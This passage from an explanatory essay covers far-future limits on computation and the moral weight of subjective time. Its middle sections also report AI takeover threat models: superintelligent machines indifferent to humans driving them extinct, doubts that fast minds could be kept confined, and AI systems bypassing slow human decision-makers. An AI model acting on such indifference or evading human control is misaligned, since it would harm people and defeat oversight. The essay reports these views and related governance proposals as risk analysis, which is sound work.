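| 100 million times | 0.3 K | 0.1% | 5.5 trillion | 90% |
| 10¹⁶ times | 0.0003 K | a millionth | 550 trillion | 99% |
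| 10²⁴ times | 0.0000003 K | a billionth | 55,000 trillion | 99.9% |

Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity would need about 6 × 10³⁰ joules to live for ever, roughly the energy the Sun gives off in a few hours.

Dyson thought immortality with a finite memory would be "highly unsatisfactory", because people would eventually have to erase memories of their origins to make room for new experiences. The number of atoms available limits how large a digital memory can grow. He suggested storing information in a continuous quantity instead, such as the angle between two stars, which a civilisation could measure to more and more digits as the universe expanded. The capacity of such a memory would grow without limit, but only as the logarithm of time.

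### Krauss and Starkman's refutation

In 1998, astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. They call the cause dark energy, and its simplest form is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space whose density never changes. Krauss and Starkman showed in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000) that Dyson's scheme can't work in a universe dominated by such a constant.

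The accelerating expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy. The horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can ever reach an observer, also gives space a permanent temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins. Cooling a mind below that temperature uses more energy than it saves.

With a floor on the temperature, each thought requires a minimum amount of energy, so a finite energy supply can support only a finite amount of thought. If a moment of human experience takes 10²³ bits, as Dyson estimated, it uses at least about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ joules. If nothing else went wrong, the energy that the Sun gives off in its lifetime could power about 10⁶⁶ years of one person's experience.

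Krauss and Starkman also argued that no civilisation could think for ever in any expanding universe, with or without a cosmological constant:

- Matter thins out as space expands, and a machine's gravity can pull it in from only a limited region. Even an infinite universe would yield a finite amount of energy.
- Hibernating minds need an alarm clock. The clock uses energy, and when it finally breaks, nobody is awake to repair it.
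- Very cold objects radiate poorly. At a millionth of a kelvin, heat radiation has a typical wavelength of about three kilometres, and Dyson's formula fails for bodies much smaller than that.
- A finite machine has a finite number of possible states, so it must eventually repeat thoughts it has already had.

Some of these objections have possible answers. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* cites a proof that a system can have some chance of lasting for ever if it keeps adding backup copies, even very slowly. But a civilisation with finite matter can't keep adding backup clocks. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson replied that analogue computers, which don't work in discrete steps, would save the core of his argument. He accepted that it would still fail if the universe's expansion kept accelerating.

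Krauss and Starkman put the ultimate limit on a civilisation's lifetime between 10⁵⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰ years. Other problems would arise much sooner. The last ordinary stars burn out within about 10¹⁴ years, and most stars drift out of their galaxies within about 10¹⁹ years. If protons decay, which nobody has observed, matter will disappear, though not for at least 10³⁴ years.

### Tipler's final collapse

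The physicist Frank Tipler proposed that minds could have infinitely many thoughts in a finite time if the universe stopped expanding and collapsed. The collapsing universe would become hotter without limit, and he thought minds could use the growing supply of energy to think faster and faster. One thought might take half of the time remaining before the end, the next thought half of what was left, and so on, as in Solomonoff's series of doublings. Tipler called the end the Omega Point.

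Dyson concluded in 1979 that minds in a collapsing universe could have only a finite subjective life, because their energy needs would grow too quickly. He assumed an even collapse. Tipler relied on an uneven one, in which space shrinks faster in some directions than in others and the resulting temperature differences provide power. The minds would have to steer the collapse to keep this going, using machines that worked at temperatures far beyond any that physicists understand.

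The observed acceleration of the universe's expansion is a more direct objection to Tipler's scheme, because a universe that keeps expanding faster never collapses. The scheme could work only if dark energy changed enough to reverse the expansion.

### What changing dark energy would alter

Evidence that dark energy may be changing comes mainly from DESI, an instrument on a telescope in Arizona, used to map galaxies and measure how fast the universe expanded at different times. Its first results, in 2024, gave tentative evidence that dark energy has weakened. In March 2025, a map of nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars (very bright galactic centres) strengthened that evidence.

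Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě* reports that the 2025 DESI data disagree with constant dark energy by 2.3 sigma on their own and by 3.1 sigma when combined with data on the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Sigmas measure how unlikely a result would be by chance. Adding data from exploding stars gives between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on which catalogue astronomers use. Chance alone would produce a 2.8-sigma result about once in 200 tries and a 4.2-sigma result about once in 37,000. Physicists normally require 5 sigma, or about one in 1.7 million, to claim a discovery.

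Later evidence has been mixed. In November 2025, a study claimed that the expansion is already slowing down. Phil Wiseman of the University of Southampton and his colleagues disputed this in 2026 (*Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*). Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reported in August that another result had shifted part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy. But Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. DESI's team expects to finish analysing all five years of its main survey in 2027.

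If dark energy faded away and the universe kept expanding, the permanent floor on temperature could disappear. That would remove the biggest obstacle to Dyson's scheme, although Krauss and Starkman's more general objections would remain. But if the density of dark energy fell more slowly than the inverse square of the universe's size, the expansion would still accelerate, and every civilisation would still have access to only a finite region.

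If dark energy changed so much that the universe collapsed, Tipler's scheme would meet its first requirement. Schilling describes such a collapse as a remote possibility. Dark energy could instead grow stronger and eventually tear everything apart, in which case a civilisation should use its energy before then. We can't tell from measurements of the past 13 billion years which of these will happen, because dark energy could behave differently over the next trillion.

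### Is it worth waiting for a colder universe?

Even if thinking can't go on for ever, a civilisation might get more of it by waiting. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković suggested this in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, where they proposed the aestivation hypothesis. It holds that advanced civilisations have already gathered their resources and are now sleeping until the universe gets colder. (Animals that aestivate sleep through the summer.)

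The argument starts from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which is proportional to temperature. Space is now at about 3 kelvins and should reach its minimum temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule will then be able to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. The mass of the Earth, converted into energy then, could power more computation than the whole observable universe could now.

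Minds that paused themselves wouldn't notice the wait, but they might not survive it. If their chance of being destroyed were one in a trillion each year, they would have about a 25% chance of waking up, and a 10³⁰-fold reward would easily justify the risk. If it were one in a billion, their chance of waking up would be about one in 10⁶⁰⁸, so they would do better to start thinking at once.

The full gain, a factor of 10³⁰, would also be very hard to achieve. At the lowest temperature, a civilisation the size of a supercluster (a vast group of galaxies) would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing one bit. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković considered 10⁻⁸ kelvins more realistic, because below that temperature most memory errors come from quantum effects that cooling doesn't reduce. Space should get that cold in about 270 billion years, and the gain would then be a factor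 of about 300 million.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) replied in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that a civilisation doesn't need to sleep to get this benefit. Bennett, who had proved that any computation can run reversibly, and his co-authors pointed out that a computer can swap each random bit for a blank one from a store it controls, instead of sending its disorder into space. A store of a billion blank bits can absorb a billion random ones at any temperature, so waiting doesn't make the store more useful.

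Anything that hasn't reached equilibrium can be used in the same way. For instance, a hot object and a cold one can drive an engine that moves disorder out of a computer's memory until the two reach the same temperature. The universe is still full of such differences. Using them now needn't limit what the civilisation can do later, because it can store the disorder and release it when space is colder.

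Waiting would pay only after a civilisation had taken control of all the matter within reach and brought it to a single temperature. Only the difference between that matter and the cooling space around it would then be left to use. If the matter has temperature *T*ᵣ and space has temperature *T*, the civilisation can erase at most

bits = *C* ÷ (*k* ln 2) × (*T*ᵣ/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*ᵣ/*T*))

where *C* is the heat capacity of the matter and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Suppose the matter is at 300 kelvins. When space is at 3 kelvins, the last bracket is about 94. If the civilisation waits until space is at 0.003 kelvins, the bracket is about 100,000, so it can erase over 1,000 times as many bits. If it instead cools its matter to 3 kelvins straight away and then keeps pace with space as it cools, it gains almost nothing more.

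Bennett and colleagues accept that a colder universe could allow far more thinking in total, but they argue that this is no reason for anyone to be asleep now. On their argument, civilisations have a reason to seize as much matter as they can early on, so aestivation is a poor explanation for why we don't see any. They acknowledge that they left out some practical problems, such as the limits of insulation. If disorder leaked out of the stores while space was still warm, early thinking would reduce the amount of thinking possible later.

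### When slow minds win

While there is still unclaimed matter, fast minds can design better probes, reach resources before their rivals and replace the energy they waste. Once all the matter is claimed, they can no longer replace that energy.

*That is not dead which can eternal lie* calculates how much a civilisation could gain by using less power and so running colder. The total number of bits it could erase is proportional to

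*P*^(−1/4)

where *P* is the power it uses, as long as its own heat keeps it warmer than space. Using a ten-thousandth of the power would give it ten times as much thinking, spread over 10,000 times as long.

A civilisation that spread the energy of a supercluster over 10³³ years would use about as much power as a dim star and could erase roughly 10⁹⁰ bits. (The paper gives 10⁸⁰, but its own figures for power and temperature imply 10⁹⁰.) If it used only ten billion watts, it could run for about 6 × 10⁴⁴ years and erase 10⁹³ bits.

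Because running slower saves on friction but not on repairing errors, there is a best speed even with unlimited time. On the assumptions of Bennett and colleagues, a step that takes a time τ costs roughly

*a*/τ + *b*τ

where *a* measures friction and *b* measures errors. The cost is lowest when τ = √(*a*/*b*). If engineers made errors 100 times rarer, the best speed would be ten times slower, and each step would cost a tenth as much.

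Slow minds would also find it easier to stay in touch, even across a supercluster, where a message takes 326 million years.

But a civilisation can safely slow down only if nobody else can take its energy. Suppose two groups draw on the same store of energy and one uses 1,000 times as much power as the other. The faster group gets 99.9% of the energy, even though it uses that energy less efficiently. To avoid this race, the groups would have to divide the store securely or submit to a singleton. The accelerating expansion of the universe would help only against distant rivals, since it should carry neighbouring groups of galaxies out of one another's reach within roughly 100 billion years.

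### How many lives could there be?

Bostrom's 2014 book, in a passage reproduced in *How big is the cosmic endowment*, estimated how many human lives the reachable universe could support. Probes travelling at 99% of light speed could reach about 2 × 10²⁰ stars. He assumed that a tenth of those stars have a planet that could support a billion people for a billion years, and that each person lives for a century. That gives 10¹⁶ lives per planet and about 10³⁵ altogether. If people lived in large rotating space habitats instead, he thought the total might reach 10⁴³.

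Brain emulations would raise it much further. Bostrom's calculation runs roughly as follows:

1. Computers powered by all the light of one star, and working close to the Landauer limit, could perform 10⁴⁷ operations a second.
2. With all the reachable stars, the total is about 10⁶⁷ operations a second.
3. A typical star shines for about 10¹⁸ seconds, which allows 10⁸⁵ operations.
4. An emulation needs about 10¹⁸ operations a second, so 100 subjective years take about 10²⁷.
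5. Dividing 10⁸⁵ by 10²⁷ gives 10⁵⁸ lives.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to Bostrom's emulation estimate | Number of lives |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁵⁸ |
| An emulation needs only 10¹³ operations a second, Moravec's figure | 10⁶³ |
| Each operation erases 1,000 bits | 10⁵⁵ |
| The civilisation never leaves the Milky Way | 10⁴⁹ |
| It converts all the mass of its stars into energy | 10⁶¹ |
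| Its computers run at 10⁻⁸ kelvins instead of room temperature | 10⁶⁸ |
| People remain biological and live on planets | 10³⁵ |

The results differ by a factor of 10³³. Bostrom called 10⁵⁸ a lower bound, but the figure holds only if a civilisation survives, spreads at close to the speed of light and spends its energy on human-like minds. He also assumed there are no aliens. If aliens had already claimed 99.9% of the reachable stars, the total would fall to 10⁵⁵.

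A reader of the passage objects that future minds may not resemble separate, short-lived people. If each mind used a million times as much computing as a human emulation, the 10⁸⁵ operations would support 10⁵² lives instead of 10⁵⁸, though the total amount of thinking would be the same.

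## What would happen to humans alongside much faster minds?

Writers have predicted that people living beside much faster minds would die out, end up like animals, merge with the machines or retire rich. Which outcome seems likely depends mostly on what the fast minds would want and whether they would respect human property, and nobody knows either. In every case, an ordinary human decision would seem to the machines to take years or centuries. In 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for tools to control the pace of AI development, but a company that slows down alone risks falling behind.

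### Extinction, or life as an animal

Vinge thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence of his idea. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He considered human extinction a real possibility. He also repeated a remark by Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, that governments with such powerful technology might decide they no longer needed citizens. Rulers today depend on people for labour, revenue and military force, and that dependence would end once machines provided all three.

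The forecast of extinction depends on the assumptions that fast minds would be indifferent to people, and that keeping people alive would mean giving up something those minds wanted. They wouldn't need to hate people to wipe them out. Humans have wiped out many species just by farming the land those species lived on.

Vinge suggested that extinction might not be the scariest outcome. Large superhuman minds might use human-level minds as components, much as engineers put small computers inside machines. Some might only process signals. Others might be very human-like, yet so single-minded about their work that people today would consider them mentally ill. These might be the closest thing to humans left, though they wouldn't be flesh and blood. This depends on human-level minds remaining an efficient way to do some jobs, which seems doubtful if engineers can design something simpler for each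 job.

Vinge found some hope in a rule he remembered from Good, though he couldn't trace the source: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." A superintelligence might follow this rule because it could one day meet something greater than itself. Vinge liked the idea but admitted it was hard to say what the machine would gain. It would benefit only if its own superiors noticed how it had treated people and cared.

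### Machine children and merged minds

In *Mind Children*, Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. They would learn from people, overtake them and eventually become independent, while humans, like ageing parents, faded out. Economic competition would drive the change, since firms and countries that used machines would outdo those that relied on people.

Moravec's story ends more happily than Vinge's because he assumed the machines would inherit enough of human culture for people to welcome them as heirs. The machines would also have to support people who no longer did useful work. Parents have about 20 years to pass on their values. At a thousandfold speedup, a machine would experience 20 years in about a week, so people would have to get its values right before switching it on.

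Kurzweil expects people to join the machines instead, by adding artificial parts to their brains until those parts do most of the thinking. This resembles Vinge's intelligence amplification, which he thought would be easier than building an AI from scratch. He had hoped it would also be safer, because people would take part in the change, but he concluded only that it might give them more options. A reader of his draft essay pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an amplified human, because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly.

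A merger keeps humans in charge only if the human part continues to contribute. Vinge estimated that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second. If the machine part ran 1,000 times faster than the brain, it would receive 1,000 bits from the human part in each subjective second, and at a millionfold speedup it would receive one bit.

Chess is a small example of the same problem. Vinge suggested tournaments for human-computer teams, and organisers later held them. For some years a good team could beat the best programs, but the programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little.

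Even the best outcome Vinge could imagine troubled him. Humans would become their own successors, and those who preferred to stay as they were would be safe and might even believe they were the masters. But a mind that never grew would start to repeat itself after a few thousand years, and one that grew enough to avoid this might feel little kinship with the person it had once been. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human's would face that choice within a few calendar years.

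### Retirement while history speeds past

Hanson expects most humans in his emulation economy to retire. Anyone could copy a good emulated worker, so wages would fall to roughly the cost of running an emulation, which is too little for a human to live on. Humans would have to rely on shares, land and other investments. The era might last only a year or two, but a typical emulation would live through one or two thousand subjective years in that time.

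Retired humans could become very rich while losing nearly all their influence. Suppose the economy doubles every four weeks and human investments double every five. After a year, a retiree would be about 1,350 times richer, but her share of the economy would have fallen to a sixth of what it was.

What happened to humans would depend on whether their property rights held. Hanson argues that emulations would need the same laws to protect their property from one another, so robbing humans would alarm other owners. Workers today could similarly band together to take pensioners' savings, but they don't. However, governments have often confiscated one group's property while protecting everyone else's. Humans' property would also have to stay protected for a thousand years or more as emulations experience time, and few legal systems have protected property for that long. People who owned nothing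 to begin with would depend on charity.

### A rich world with no one conscious in it

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a future society that he compared to a Disneyland without children. Nobody in it is conscious, so nobody benefits, though an economist might mistake it for a success because output keeps growing and the technology is astonishingly advanced.

Competition could gradually remove consciousness from the minds that do the work. Minds that gave up play, friendship and rest could do the same work for less. Employers might then replace whole minds with specialised modules, such as one for planning and another for negotiating. If consciousness used computing power without improving the work, the cheapest combinations of modules would leave it out.

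This argument holds only if intelligent work doesn't require consciousness. If certain kinds of thinking always produce consciousness, competition would preserve it for as long as those kinds of thinking gave an advantage. Philosophers disagree about whether they do, and nobody has a test that could settle the question. People might not notice if consciousness disappeared, because a machine that had learned from human writing could describe feelings it didn't have. A singleton could guard against this loss by supporting conscious minds that couldn't compete, but its rulers would need to know which minds were conscious.

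### Decisions that take centuries

Suppose the machines were friendly and wanted people to keep making the important decisions. They would still have to wait for them.

| Human process | Outside time | Subjective time at 1,000 times | At a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moment's thought | 1 second | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| A night's sleep | 8 hours | 11 months | 900 years |
| The Cuban Missile Crisis | 13 days | 36 years | 36,000 years |
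| A quick legislative process | 3 months | 250 years | 250,000 years |
| A term of office | 4 years | 4,000 years | 4 million years |

If minds that thought a thousand times faster than humans raised a problem, and humans took three months to pass a law addressing it, those minds would experience the delay as 250 years. Vinge doubted that people could keep such minds confined in the meantime.

People would struggle even if only technology sped up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The first atomic bomb test comes roughly 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote of the real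 crisis that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a very different and riskier course.

The danger comes from speeding up technology while people think at their usual pace. If everything sped up equally, including people, the same events would happen sooner. To picture this mismatch, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining the last century at its real speed, but with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

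They expect AI to cause such a decade because the amount of research it can do grows far faster than the number of human researchers. They estimate that AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year once it matched human effort, which grows by about 4% a year. A year after the two were equal, total effort would be about 13 times larger. They acknowledge that slow experiments would hold back some fields much more than others.

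Governments could hand urgent decisions to AI advisers that think just as fast. But an adviser that met a minister once a day would live through 2.7 subjective years between meetings, so the minister could review only the general direction of its work. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some hard decisions will come before anyone has an adviser they can trust. They want governments to do the slow work in advance, such as agreeing to share power and drafting laws on the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space.

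The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses a more extreme comparison in *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*. He describes showing people a slow-motion film in which a crowd hardly seems to move, then asking them to imagine AI systems running 10 million times faster than humans. In one calendar year, those systems would have 10 million subjective years to act in a world full of people who seemed as still as plants. Critch thinks a civilisation like that could easily end up with no humans left alive, much as human civilisation shows little regard for wildlife. One reader calculated that the film is only about 26 times slower than life, so the contrast between humans and such AI systems would be far greater than the film shows.

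Other readers objected that thinking faster doesn't make a machine's body move faster. The energy of a moving object rises with the square of its speed, so a drone flying 100 times faster would need at least 10,000 times the energy. An AI that had to persuade people to act for it would also have to wait for them to answer. Several replies pointed out that it could talk to thousands of people at once, or avoid the wait by using robots. An AI that worked around people would have an advantage over one that consulted them, so the slowness of human decisions could push people out of decision-making even if nobody intended it.

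### Proposals to set the pace

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories included Pachocki, Amodei, Clark and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and later founded Safe Superintelligence.

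The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and they wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. An earlier letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, went further and called for a moratorium on superintelligence. More than 50,000 people had signed it when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered it.

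The day after "Pacing the Frontier" came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which reported his remark, calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma because any company that slowed down alone would put itself at a disadvantage.

Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race, and the outcomes are worth this much to them:

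| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

A and B each gain one point by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred to slow down and get 3.

A fine of two points for racing would change that only if the chance of getting caught were above 50%, because the racer gains one point. Inspectors would therefore need reliable ways to tell how fast a company's research was moving, and the signatories say that nobody has them yet.

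Vinge argued in 1993 that no effort to prevent the singularity could succeed for good. He wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government was terrified of it. He reasoned that each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or artistic advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first.

This is a good argument against one country stopping alone. It's weaker against an agreement that covers every serious competitor, and it doesn't rule out delaying the change. Vinge himself compared the singularity to an avalanche that small things can set off, and he thought people were still free to choose the starting conditions.

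Enforcement would get harder over time, however. Today's most capable models need enormous data centres, which are difficult to hide. But MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project that needed 100,000 chips would need about 400 five years later. An agreement that limited computing power would have to keep lowering the limit, which would eventually cover machines that many universities and firms own.

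A slowdown would also postpone the benefits of AI, including any medical progress. It would give people longer to prepare for the mismatch in decision speed but wouldn't remove it, because fast minds, once they existed, would still think faster than any parliament.

Governments have already delayed some products. Fortune reports that Anthropic withdrew two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of one of its own. But delaying a release doesn't necessarily slow research, because the company can keep using the model internally.

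### Does a fast year count for more?

If fast minds can suffer or feel pleasure, people will also have to decide how much those minds' experiences count. Eight million minds running at 1,000 times human speed would live through as many subjective years each year as everyone alive today. If each subjective year counts equally, human welfare could quickly become a small part of the total.

Animal species may also differ in how fast time seems to pass. People see a flickering light as steady above about 60 flashes a second, while a small bird called the pied flycatcher can still see the flicker at more than twice that rate. Perhaps each second feels longer to the bird. In *The Subjective Experience of Time* (2020), the research group Rethink Priorities estimated about a 70% chance that species differ in their experience of time in morally relevant ways.

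The Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen thinks the length of a pain should be measured by the clock. In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), he examines what it could mean for time to feel slow and argues that neither of the two most plausible accounts gives us a reason to care whether it does.

On one account, we judge the speed of events against the speed of our own thoughts, so when our thoughts race, the world seems to slow down. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop, though it took only a few seconds. Mogensen finds this account plausible, but he doesn't see why racing thoughts should by themselves make a pain worse.

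The other account treats experience as a series of frames, like a film, so a second with more frames feels longer. If consciousness switched off between frames, packing them closer together could make pain worse, but only by filling more clock time with it. If each frame lasts *x* milliseconds and each gap lasts *y*, closing the gaps can make the pain at most 1 + *y*/*x* times worse. With frames of 20 milliseconds and gaps of 30, the limit is 2.5 times, far less than a thousand.

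Many people reject Mogensen's conclusion because of a thought experiment about simulation. Suppose scientists record everything that happens in a woman's brain during her life and replay it twice on a computer, once over decades and once in less than an hour. She has exactly the same experiences in both replays and can't tell which one she is in, so surely both lives are equally good for her.

Mogensen answers with a simpler case, in which two minds have almost no memory and feel the same constant pain, one for one second and the other for two. You can match every moment of the shorter pain to a moment of the longer one, and neither mind could tell the matched moments apart. Yet the two-second pain is clearly worse, so two experiences can be indistinguishable from the inside and still differ in how bad they are.

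The example shows that the simulation argument needs another premise, but it is a very unusual case because constant pain contains no countable events, whereas both replays contain a whole life of different events in the same order. A reader of Mogensen's own summary, *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, raised a different problem. Slowing a computer's clock lengthens the pauses between signals without slowing the signals themselves. If those pauses are like periods of unconsciousness, the slow replay contains no more experience than the fast one.

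*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a draft based on a master's thesis in bioethics, tries to explain why subjective time should matter. In its thought experiment, you wake up in an arcade and learn that your whole life so far was a game that took a few minutes. Few people would accept that all their love and grief had counted for only those few minutes. The draft also treats half a second of agony that feels like a million years as worse than one ordinary second of agony.

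The draft distinguishes between two ways of adding up welfare. If people are just containers for it, the total is the amount at each moment, *E*(*t*), added up over clock time:

total = ∫ *E*(*t*) d*t*

If welfare matters because it happens to someone, the draft suggests also counting how much of that person's mental life goes by in each moment. With *T*′(*t*) as the speed of the mind, the total becomes

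total = ∫ *E*(*t*) *T*′(*t*) d*t*

A mind running at 1,000 times human speed has *T*′ = 1,000, so a year of its life counts a thousand times as much.

Mogensen replied to the author that this works only if a person is their stream of thoughts, which speeds up. If we are our feelings instead, the speed of thought seems irrelevant. The draft admits that this is a serious difficulty, but answers that measuring feelings by the clock is also a choice, one people don't make for other things in the brain. If a brain takes twice as long to process the same amount of a hormone, nobody says it has processed twice as much.

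Measuring suffering by clock time also gives strange results for very slow or very fast minds. At a ten-billionth of human speed, Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest affordable emulation, a headache that felt an hour long would last more than a million years. By the clock, it would be as bad as a million years of headaches in an ordinary person, though the sufferer would remember only an hour. By the same measure, a torturer could make a simulated victim's ordeal a thousand times less bad by running the simulation a thousand times faster.

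Mogensen gives a 10% to 30% chance that differences in subjective time matter morally across the animal kingdom, though he says his view isn't very stable. If the same odds applied to digital minds, fast minds would still have a great deal of moral weight. At 10%, a mind that lived a thousand subjective years in one calendar year would count on average for about 100 ordinary years (0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1), and at 30% for about 300. This averaging assumes that welfare measured in subjective time and welfare measured in calendar time share a common scale, which many philosophers would dispute.
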